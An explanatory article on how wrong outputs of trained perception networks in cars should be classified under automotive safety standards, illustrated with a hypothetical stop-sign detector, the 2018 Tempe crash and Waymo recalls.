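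The last step is mistaken. Repetition and the need for redesign distinguish systematic faults from random hardware faults, but they don't establish that something is a fault. A fault is an abnormal condition, so the argument also needs the premise that the weights are abnormal.

Those who call a wrong output a systematic fault can reply that a program with a bug also runs as written, and has from the start. If the program is abnormal because it doesn't do what it should, the network is abnormal too. eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES*, an engineering company's guide, illustrates systematic faults with a customer's specification that contains incorrect requirements. Under ISO 21448, that would be an insufficiency of specification, so the two categories already overlapped in ordinary engineering.

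### The argument that it isn't

Opponents point out that nothing in the car deviates from its design. The processor works, the code is correct, and the weights are the ones the developers released. The ISO/IEC report similarly distinguishes malicious inputs that disrupt the execution of the software from those that make a model compute a wrong output "without causing malfunctions at the software level" (Bureau of Indian Standards edition).

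"As designed" can mean that the weights are what the training procedure produced, or that they are what the developers wanted. A trained model meets the first meaning but may not meet the second. Ordinary software can usually be checked for correctness against a detailed specification. According to ISO/IEC, machine-learning functions depend less on a specification and more on observed data. No document gives the correct value for any individual weight, so nobody can identify an abnormal value by comparing it with a specified one.

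A trained model's outputs still have to meet requirements, but these are often statistical. Hawkins requires his stop-sign detector to be right in 95% of frames. If a car records 170 frames on its way to a sign, the detector can miss the sign in eight of them and stay above 95%. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines an error as a discrepancy from the "true, specified or theoretically correct" value. Each missed frame is an error because the true value is that the sign is there. But the paper defines a failure as either the loss of a required function or operation other than as required. The requirement permits the eight misses, so on this reading the detector has made eight errors without failing.

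Suppose a detector must be right in at least 95% of frames but is right in only 93%. The detector violates the requirement, but no single miss does. Of seven misses in 100 frames, the requirement allows five, and nobody can say which two are the extra ones, so any fault belongs to the network as a whole.

This reasoning works for isolated misses but is less convincing for a detector like Detector B, which meets the 95% requirement yet never finds certain signs. Describing those misses as permitted would be unhelpful.

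Random hardware faults are commonly given a permitted rate, but errors from a shared network are distributed differently. Suppose a hardware part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any given day. In a fleet of 100,000 cars with one such part each, about one part fails per day. If the cars all use a network that can't recognise a new road sign, every car that passes the sign is affected. Adding a second copy of the network to each car doesn't help, because the copy can't recognise the sign either.

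Egawa and Mariani therefore combine redundancy with diversity, for instance by using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. They present this as a measure against systematic failures. Diversity has limits too, because adversarial patterns designed for one network often work on networks with a different architecture.

A network's errors are usually systematic in the ordinary sense, because they recur and affect every car with the same weights, but not every weakness behind them is a fault. It seems most useful to reserve "systematic fault" for cases in which a program, a person or a process departed from what the developers had specified or clearly intended.

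### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the cases

The public parts of ISO/PAS 8800 don't directly address whether a wrong output is a systematic fault. The document covers malfunctions by tailoring ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies by extending ISO 21448. Its introduction presents the causal model as a way to understand the sources of insufficiencies, and describes the safety analysis as focused on them too. This suggests that ISO regards the missed raincoat mainly as an insufficiency.

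The scope statement is less clear. ISO includes "systematic errors" of AI elements and gives the trained model as an example of an AI element. A trained model can apparently have systematic errors as well as output insufficiencies, but ISO doesn't explain in the statement how to distinguish the two.

Hawkins reports that developers must fulfil ISO 26262 to argue that there is no unreasonable risk from random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". The word "classic" may imply that trained models can have a new kind of systematic fault, which ISO 26262 alone doesn't cover, or it may just mean familiar problems such as coding mistakes. Either way, fulfilling ISO 26262 isn't enough to address the raincoat case.

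Skoglund and colleagues, by contrast, refer to "systematic faults in AI design". They say that trained systems are prone to subtle design flaws whose hazards may appear only under specific conditions, which is very close to a functional insufficiency with a triggering condition. They also mention performance insufficiencies, which they attribute to technical limitations, but give no test for distinguishing these from systematic faults. The disagreement has little effect on their method, because they assign the AI model to a process based on ISO/PAS 8800 and conventional components to ISO 26262.

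The terms could still change, because ISO is revising the vocabulary of ISO 26262. Part 2 of the planned ISO 8800 series, which ISO registered as a project on 7 October 2026, will contain general requirements for preventing hazards from "AI errors". If those requirements apply regardless of an error's cause, developers may have less reason to argue about whether a wrong output is a systematic fault.

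### When ISO 26262 is enough

The dispute over whether a wrong output is a systematic fault hardly matters for some AI models, because ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient on its own for them. It equates these models with Class I in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI technology by how far existing functional safety standards can cover it. The table follows the Bureau of Indian Standards edition.

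| Class | Coverage by existing standards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Sufficient | A simple linear function whose coefficients engineers chose or checked |
| II | Partial, but developers can find additional methods that reduce the risk enough | A deep network for which such methods exist |
| III | Insufficient, and no adequate additional methods are known | A deep network for which no such methods exist |

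Parts of a single component can belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

The report also grades how the AI is used, from level A1, where it can make automated decisions in a safety-related system, to level D, where it can't affect the safety function. Existing standards are enough for all three classes at level D. ISO relates ISO/PAS 8800 to levels A1, A2 (use without automated decisions, such as diagnostics) and C (indirect influence on safety), but doesn't use the levels or classes in its own text.

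The Indian edition allows learned parameters to count as Class I if people can analyse and verify them, so whether a machine or a person chose the parameters doesn't determine the class. For example, suppose a simple battery model estimates charge as *a* × voltage + *b*, and a program finds *a* and *b* from data. If *a* comes out negative, the model predicts less charge at higher voltage, which an engineer can see is wrong for this battery. Engineers know roughly what *a* should be, so they can call a negative value abnormal and treat it as an ordinary systematic fault. They couldn't see an equivalent mistake spread over a million weights.

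Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML", is ISO's own account of where ISO 26262 falls short. The annex, on pages 130 to 136, is informative, so it contains no requirements. Only its title and page numbers are public, and they don't show which gaps ISO found. The title of Annex F, on identifying software units in systems based on neural networks, suggests one likely difficulty. ISO 26262 calls for testing software units, and it isn't obvious whether the unit is a layer, the code that computes it, or the whole trained network.

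Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469 examines how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. ISO/IEC present it as an example of extending existing measures against *systematic failures*. IEC 61508 distinguishes these from random hardware failures and has no separate category for functional insufficiencies. The same fault may therefore be classified as a functional insufficiency in a car and a systematic failure in a factory, partly because road vehicles have ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. Further examples may follow in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, whose draft completed a round of voting and comments in April 2026.

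### Borderline cases

The table sorts some difficult cases by asking what departed from the specification or the developers' clear intention.

| Case | What departed | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| A program mirrors training images but not their labels | The training code | Systematic fault in the code, which causes an insufficiency in the network |
| Annotators mislabel a few scattered images | Individual labels | Dataset insufficiency |
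| Annotators label every small child as a bollard | The labelling process | Systematic process failure, which causes an insufficiency in the network |
| A conversion program swaps two colour channels | The converted network | Systematic fault |
| Conversion rounds the weights as planned, but accuracy falls too far | Nothing in the conversion | Performance insufficiency |
| Radiation changes a weight in one car's memory | That car's hardware | Random hardware fault |
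| Developers release a damaged weights file to every car | The release process | Systematic fault |

Developers often create extra training images by altering existing ones, and a bug in this step, called data augmentation, can make a detector miss pedestrians. Suppose an image is 1,000 pixels wide and a pedestrian stands between pixels 100 and 140. Mirroring the image moves her to between 860 and 900, but the bug leaves her label at 100 to 140. If the program mirrors half the images, half the pedestrians near the edges have no label where they appear. By the earlier formula for missing labels, the network's best confidence for pedestrians near the edges is about 0.5, so a detector with a threshold of 0.7 misses them. Pedestrians in the middle keep roughly correct labels, so a concentration of misses near the edges would be a clue to this bug.

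The faulty code never runs in the car, and the car's own software works as released. The faulty code is a systematic fault and the network has an insufficiency, so both terms are correct. The case is harder when the augmentation itself uses AI. Hawkins adds rain and glare to images with a generative model and checks random samples. If that model sometimes adds so much rain that nobody could recognise a sign, there may be no incorrect line of code.

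One of Hawkins's data requirements is that every box labelled in an image contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Strictly, a single box that is too small violates this requirement. People do most of the labelling, and Hawkins expects more errors as the team grows. Random checks can't rule these errors out. If engineers check 300 random labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all the labels are wrong. In a set of 52,000 images with one sign each, up to about 500 labels could still be wrong.

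The requirements Hawkins reports use the term "dataset insufficiencies" for safety-relevant defects in data. The term suits scattered mistakes, which developers can reduce but not eliminate. If all the annotators mislabel every small child, the cause is more specific, and correcting their instructions or training should remove it.

**Faulty conversion.** ISO/IEC place the software that translates a model into executable code under existing functional safety methods. As with compression, engineers can compare the network before and after conversion, but the test must allow for intended rounding. An unintended error, such as swapped colour channels, would usually cause much larger differences.

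The effect of a corrupted weight depends on which bit changes. Suppose a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Changing its last bit alters it by about 0.00000006, which is unlikely to matter. Changing the first bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may make the network's output useless.

If hardware damage changes a bit in one car's copy of the network weights, the network repeats its error on the same image until the car reloads them. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make an error systematic. Reloading the correct weights fixes this car without a redesign. If the released file contains the same wrong bit, every car has the error and reloading the file doesn't remove it. Skoglund and colleagues note that artificial faults of this kind can represent either hardware damage or development mistakes. To tell which has occurred, engineers can compare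 the weights in the car with the released file, and the released file with the output of training.

These classifications are one reasonable way to apply the public definitions, and ISO may classify some cases differently. DIN's planned technical report *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, begun in June 2026, may provide official examples.

### What the label changes

If developers treat a weakness as a systematic fault, the ASIL determines how rigorous their methods must be. For instance, the software part of the first edition of ISO 26262 makes no recommendation on independent parallel redundancy for ASIL A or B, recommends it for C and highly recommends it for D. No ASIL sets a permitted rate of systematic faults.

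Some of these process measures reveal little about a trained network. A common test criterion for ordinary software is the share of program statements that the tests execute. Processing one image executes practically every statement in a simple network's code, so a single test could come close to 100% even if the network misses half of all pedestrians.

For a functional insufficiency, developers can use a quantitative acceptance criterion. If the criterion is one undesired event per million kilometres, they need about 3 million kilometres of driving without an event to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. This testing is expensive, but it measures how often the car goes wrong.

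A permitted error rate can also hide mistakes that developers could easily correct. Suppose a detector meets its target despite the mirrored-label bug. Developers who see only an insufficiency may accept it, when recognising a systematic fault in the training code would lead them to fix it and benefit the next network too. But if they called every missed frame a fault, they could never finish correcting them. Developers need both permitted rates and fault correction, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

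### A hazard without an ASIL

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, a paper by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a case in which looking only for faults would miss the hazard. A car has a function that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on motorways, though the driver remains responsible for supervising it. On a similar road next to a motorway, the perception system wrongly places the car on the motorway, so the car offers the function. The driver accepts, the system computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

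The functional safety analysis rates severity at S2, exposure at E2 and controllability at C2. In the paper's ASIL table, this combination gives QM, so the function has no ASIL. The table gives QM when the three numbers add up to 6 or less, and ASIL A, B, C and D for totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10. The ratings here total 6, so raising any one of them by a step would give ASIL A.

That makes the controllability rating important. The paper assigns the function no ASIL because the driver is responsible for activating it only where it is safe. It later argues that drivers may not know which conditions are safe, which weakens this justification. If this confusion raised the rating from C2 to C3, the function would have an ASIL.

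The SOTIF analysis also rates the hazard S2 and C2 but doesn't use exposure at this stage. It requires a closer assessment of the remaining risk because both ratings are above zero. A QM function can therefore have a SOTIF hazard. Half of the 36 combinations in the ASIL table are QM, although severity and controllability are above zero in all 36.

The paper states this condition inconsistently, sometimes requiring both severity and controllability to be above zero and sometimes only one of them. Requiring both makes more sense, since there is little to assess if nobody can be hurt or if people can generally control the situation. The paper also claims that no functional safety hazard corresponds to a SOTIF hazard if severity or controllability is rated 1. Its table contradicts this, because S3, E4 and C1 give ASIL B. If the claim means that the result is always QM, it is true only when both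 are 1. The hands-off case is outside that range, and is QM because the situation is rare.

Qualcomm's engineers then assume for their example that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, but they don't measure that risk. The example therefore shows how a QM function can need SOTIF measures, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous this function is. If the developers had treated wrong outputs only as systematic faults, the QM rating would have called for only ordinary quality management.

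The SOTIF requirement leads to two requirements for the AI that recognises the permitted roads. It must be right at least 99% of the time, and it must make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second limit is much stricter. At five outputs per second, the system produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 wrong ones.

Even the stricter limit isn't enough by itself to meet the paper's example of a vehicle-level target, one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the driver and the rest of the car would have to keep at least 999 out of 1,000 false classifications from leading to such an event.

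## Classifying real failures

An invented case specifies the cause of the error, but investigators of a real failure have to work backwards from the wrong output to find the cause, often without the training data or the project's documents.

One test is to ask which single change would have removed the error: a change to the requirements, the data, the architecture (including the training settings) or the code. This test extends the experiments that separate data from architecture, and doesn't come from the public parts of ISO/PAS 8800.

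The test works only under three conditions. When the change is a new requirement, investigators must assume that the developers wrote it and then collected data, trained and tested as usual. The change must also be one the developers could reasonably have made at the time. Otherwise every failure would count as caused by a missing requirement, since a requirement that the car never drive would prevent them all. Finally, the change should remove the error in similar scenes too, because retraining with another random seed may fix one frame by chance.

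Often, any one of several changes would have prevented the failure. For example, either more data or a larger network would have removed some errors. Such a failure fits more than one class, and the record should list each of them.

### A stop-sign detector for UK roads

Hawkins's use case for BSI is a good place to start because he describes the requirements, data and tests in more detail than most accident reports do. The use case doesn't involve an accident, so the failures below are hypothetical.

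Hawkins requires the component to find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres and to place them within 1.2 metres. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the detector must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, which would allow one at 98%. It could also mean that at least 99% of frames without a stop sign must be free of false detections, which at 30 frames a second would still allow one every 3.3 seconds on average. If the car brakes for a sign that isn't there, the first change to consider is clarifying this requirement.

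**One score for three requirements.** Hawkins combines the three requirements into one for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score reflects missed signs, false signs and how well the boxes fit. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 92% of frames, places its boxes well and never reports a false sign. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is 100% for the 92% of signs it finds, so its average precision is 0.92. The detector passes, although it finds the sign in fewer than the required 95% of frames.

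Hawkins states that developers must justify the threshold against the original requirements. If they didn't, and the car missed a sign, a stricter threshold might have prevented the error. In the use case, developers train many candidate networks and choose among those that pass, so they might then have chosen a different network. More training data might also have helped.

**German images.** The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, all from German roads, although the car will drive in the UK. The developers removed signs that don't exist in the UK, but the dataset still lacks UK signs that don't exist in Germany. One data requirement calls for an equal number of samples of every sign in the UK regulations. If the system missed a UK sign because the dataset lacked it, that would be a data gap, because the requirement already covers that sign.

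Stop signs look much the same in Germany and the UK, but Germans drive on the right and usually see them on the right-hand side, so a network trained on German images might learn to expect them there. Hawkins requires images to be "sufficiently representative" of what the car's camera will record. That arguably covers the side of the road, but the check he describes compares only the cameras' performance and resolution. Either UK images or a more explicit requirement could have prevented such an error. Mirroring the German images would be a poor substitute for UK images because it would also reverse the word "STOP".

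The developers also started from a network built for an autonomous truck, to save training time. Hawkins considers the driving scenes similar enough for this. If the new network kept a weakness from the truck's network, the cause could be in the truck's training images, which aren't in the new project's dataset. An investigator would have to count those images as data too.

The requirements explicitly include heavy rain, but the developers had too few images of it, so they added artificial ones. If the detector misses a sign in a real downpour, the obvious change to test is adding real photographs of heavy rain.

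The shortage probably extends beyond rain. Hawkins asks for samples of each viable combination of conditions. He lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and sign damage, which gives 1,728 combinations. The original dataset averages only about 1,200 images per class. Some combinations aren't viable, such as strong glare in thick fog, but many of the others must have had one image or none before the developers added artificial ones.

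The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze perturbation of 0.5. Hawkins uses haze to represent fog, and the requirement covers "high" fog, but he doesn't give a visibility in metres for either.

If 0.5 means an equal blend of the image and plain white, it halves the contrast and can be roughly converted to a visibility in real fog. Under the 5% definition of visibility, fog halves the contrast of a sign 80 metres away when visibility is about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, it halves the contrast of a sign 23 metres away. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop gently, at 3 m/s², so the test would provide no evidence that the car could stop comfortably in such fog.

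If the car then drove past a stop sign, the classification would depend on what "high" meant. If "high" included a visibility of 100 metres, the requirement was adequate and the network didn't meet it, so investigators should look at the data and the architecture. If "high" didn't include that visibility, the car was driving in conditions that the requirement didn't cover. A suitable remedy, which Hawkins mentions, is to agree that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog.

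Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife were rare in the dataset, so the developers merged them into one class. If there were five such signs with 60 images each, and every other class had 300 images, the merged class would also have 300. The network would then have a better chance of learning to recognize when a wildlife sign is present.

However, the detector can no longer identify which animal the sign shows. If the car should slow down for deer but not for toads, it lacks the information it needs. Merging the classes has repaired a data gap but created a specification gap, unless someone established that the same response is safe for all the signs. If the car later fails to slow for deer, either of two changes alone would have prevented the failure. The developers could have collected more images and kept the classes separate or, much more cheaply, required the car to slow for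 every wildlife sign.

Merging can also hide the original shortage. If 280 of the 300 images show deer and 20 show toads, the class looks balanced in the dataset's statistics, but the network may still miss toad signs.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a modified Volvo, with an automated driving system it was developing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, that the road was dry and had street lighting, and that an operator was in the driver's seat.

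Fortune (2019) reports from the investigation that the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, before she had entered the car's lane. A car travelling at 65 km/h covers about 100 metres in that time and can stop within 25. But the system first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

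IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the changes did so much damage because the software treated the pedestrian as a new object with each new classification, so it couldn't use her earlier positions to calculate where she was going. While it classified her as an unknown object, it assumed that she wasn't moving. The design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB report quoted by Fortune.

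About a second before impact, the system determined that it could no longer avoid her. It didn't brake then because Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. According to PBL's comment on a system safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, emergency braking began only a fifth of a second before impact. A car travelling at 65 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² would hit her at about 60 km/h if it braked for only the last fifth of a second, and at about 40 km/h if it braked for the full second.

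The table applies the single-change test to the car's failure to predict her path and brake in time.

| Change | Likely effect | Where the change belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Require the system to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere | Better predictions, but only while it classifies her as a pedestrian | Requirements |
| Add training images of people pushing bicycles at night | Possibly a steadier classification, but still no allowance for someone crossing there | Data |
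| Use a larger or different network | The same as for data | Architecture |
| Keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes | The software could have calculated that she was moving towards the car's lane | Code, or the requirements for it |
| Brake immediately in an emergency | A slower impact, but no earlier prediction | Requirements |

Keeping her earlier positions seems the change most likely to have been enough alone, since it doesn't depend on classifying her correctly. Even then, the software might have assumed that an unknown object was stationary. The first two changes might have worked together even if neither would have worked alone.

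The discarded positions are also hard to classify. If a programming mistake caused the software to discard them, this was a systematic fault. If the code did what its specification required, which seems more likely because the behaviour was consistent, the specification was insufficient. In either case, the problem was probably in conventional software rather than in the trained network. Someone would need Uber's training images and a retrained network to find out whether the data or the architecture caused the unstable classification.

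PBL traces the cause to an earlier stage, arguing that a proper hazard identification would surely have revealed the unsuitable object categories, since pedestrians are a well-known group of vulnerable road users. This is one analyst's opinion, not an official finding, but it is plausible and would make the requirements the main problem.

Two other changes could have prevented the crash or made it less severe without removing the AI error. Uber could have left Volvo's automatic braking on, but had disabled it because the braking system's radar might have interfered with Uber's sensors. The operator could also have been watching the road instead of her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to do so as the probable cause of the crash. Before applying the test, an investigator therefore has to decide whether to explain the crash or the wrong output.

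### Waymo's school-bus recall

In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. The cars had stopped, or begun to stop, for school buses with flashing red lights, then driven on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo describes the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

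Waymo's software already had features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles" such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new method, the system sometimes inferred that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and knew of no collisions.

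Either of two changes alone would have removed this error. Waymo could have returned to the earlier prediction method, since it reports that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Instead, it changed the system's priorities, so that in the new software staying stopped for a school bus takes precedence over getting out of the way. This seems the better choice, because it should still work if a later prediction method makes the same mistake.

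The report explains the mechanism well but doesn't give enough information to classify the failure. The field "Description of the cause" is empty. Waymo doesn't specify whether the prediction method is a trained model, or whether the August release changed its data, its architecture or ordinary code. It also doesn't disclose whether any requirement covered a conflict between the two priorities. The failure involved an insufficiency of specification if no requirement did, or a systematic fault if one did and the software didn't meet it. The system's conclusion that it was blocking a stationary bus may also be a performance insufficiency.

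Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta six more. NHTSA wants to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

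In one of them, a remote assistant's wrong answer was an additional cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. A Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

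A correct answer from the assistant would have prevented this, but it isn't a change to requirements, data, architecture or code. A requirement that the car stay where it is when its own sensors indicate flashing lights might also have worked, as might a detector reliable enough that the car didn't need to query the assistant. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, but a change in priorities is very unlikely to have prevented the incident, because the car queried the assistant about what was in view and got the wrong answer.

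Waymo's original explanation could still be right. The new software may have removed the behaviour described in the recall, while other errors continued to produce the same violation. Waymo also seems to have considered recognition problems. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company mentions collecting data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". That would make sense if the cars sometimes failed to recognise the signals, but not if the only problem was how the system ranked its priorities.

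Waymo shows signs of improvement. It has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. But that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities pursue it.

### Whether analysts would agree

Two careful people could classify these cases differently. One might put the Tempe crash under requirements because the design did not account for pedestrians outside crossings, while the other might put it under code because the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

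Researchers can measure such agreement by having analysts classify the same failures independently. The share of matching answers is misleading by itself, because analysts who both choose "data" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each of two analysts assigns 60% of failures to data, 20% to requirements, 10% to architecture and 10% to code. They would agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42% of cases. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.40. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

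Agreement can be low even when the analysts are careful. If either of two changes alone would have prevented each failure and the form allows only one answer, analysts who choose between them at random will agree half the time, although neither answer is wrong. A better form would ask four yes-or-no questions per failure, one for each possible change. Researchers could then calculate agreement for each question and see where it is lowest. The question about requirements is a likely candidate, since the answer depends on documents that outsiders rarely have.

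The analysts would also need the same evidence. An analyst who had read only Waymo's recall report would probably classify the school-bus incidents as a problem of priorities, while one who had read only the NTSB's account of the January incident would look at recognition and remote assistance.

### What a wrong label costs

Misclassifying a failure can lead engineers to fix the wrong part of the system. In another Waymo recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. Their perception seems to have worked. If engineers had labelled this a data gap, they might have collected thousands of pictures of floods to improve detection that was already adequate.

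Official records sometimes don't settle how a failure should be classified. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Fixing the first problem would mean changing the cars' priorities, while fixing the second would mean improving recognition, perhaps with more training data.

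Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. Waymo has issued a second recall, which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and has stopped using freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. The published information isn't enough to tell whether the first update addressed the wrong cause or only one of several, or whether the later incidents were of a new kind.

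Keeping the cars off freeways works whatever the cause, so it is a sensible measure while the cause is unknown. Similarly, Austin's school district asked Waymo in 2025 to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Such restrictions also stop journeys that would have gone well, so a company will want to lift them as soon as it believes it has found the cause.

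Misclassifying failures can make a fix look more effective than it is. Suppose that 70 out of 100 incursions into construction zones come from wrong priorities and 30 from failures to recognise the zone, but engineers label all 100 as recognition failures. They improve the detector so that it misses half as many zones. This prevents only 15 of the 100 incursions, whereas halving the priority errors would have prevented 35. If the engineers test the new software only on recordings in which the old detector missed the zone, they will measure a 50% improvement and may send the cars back onto the freeway.
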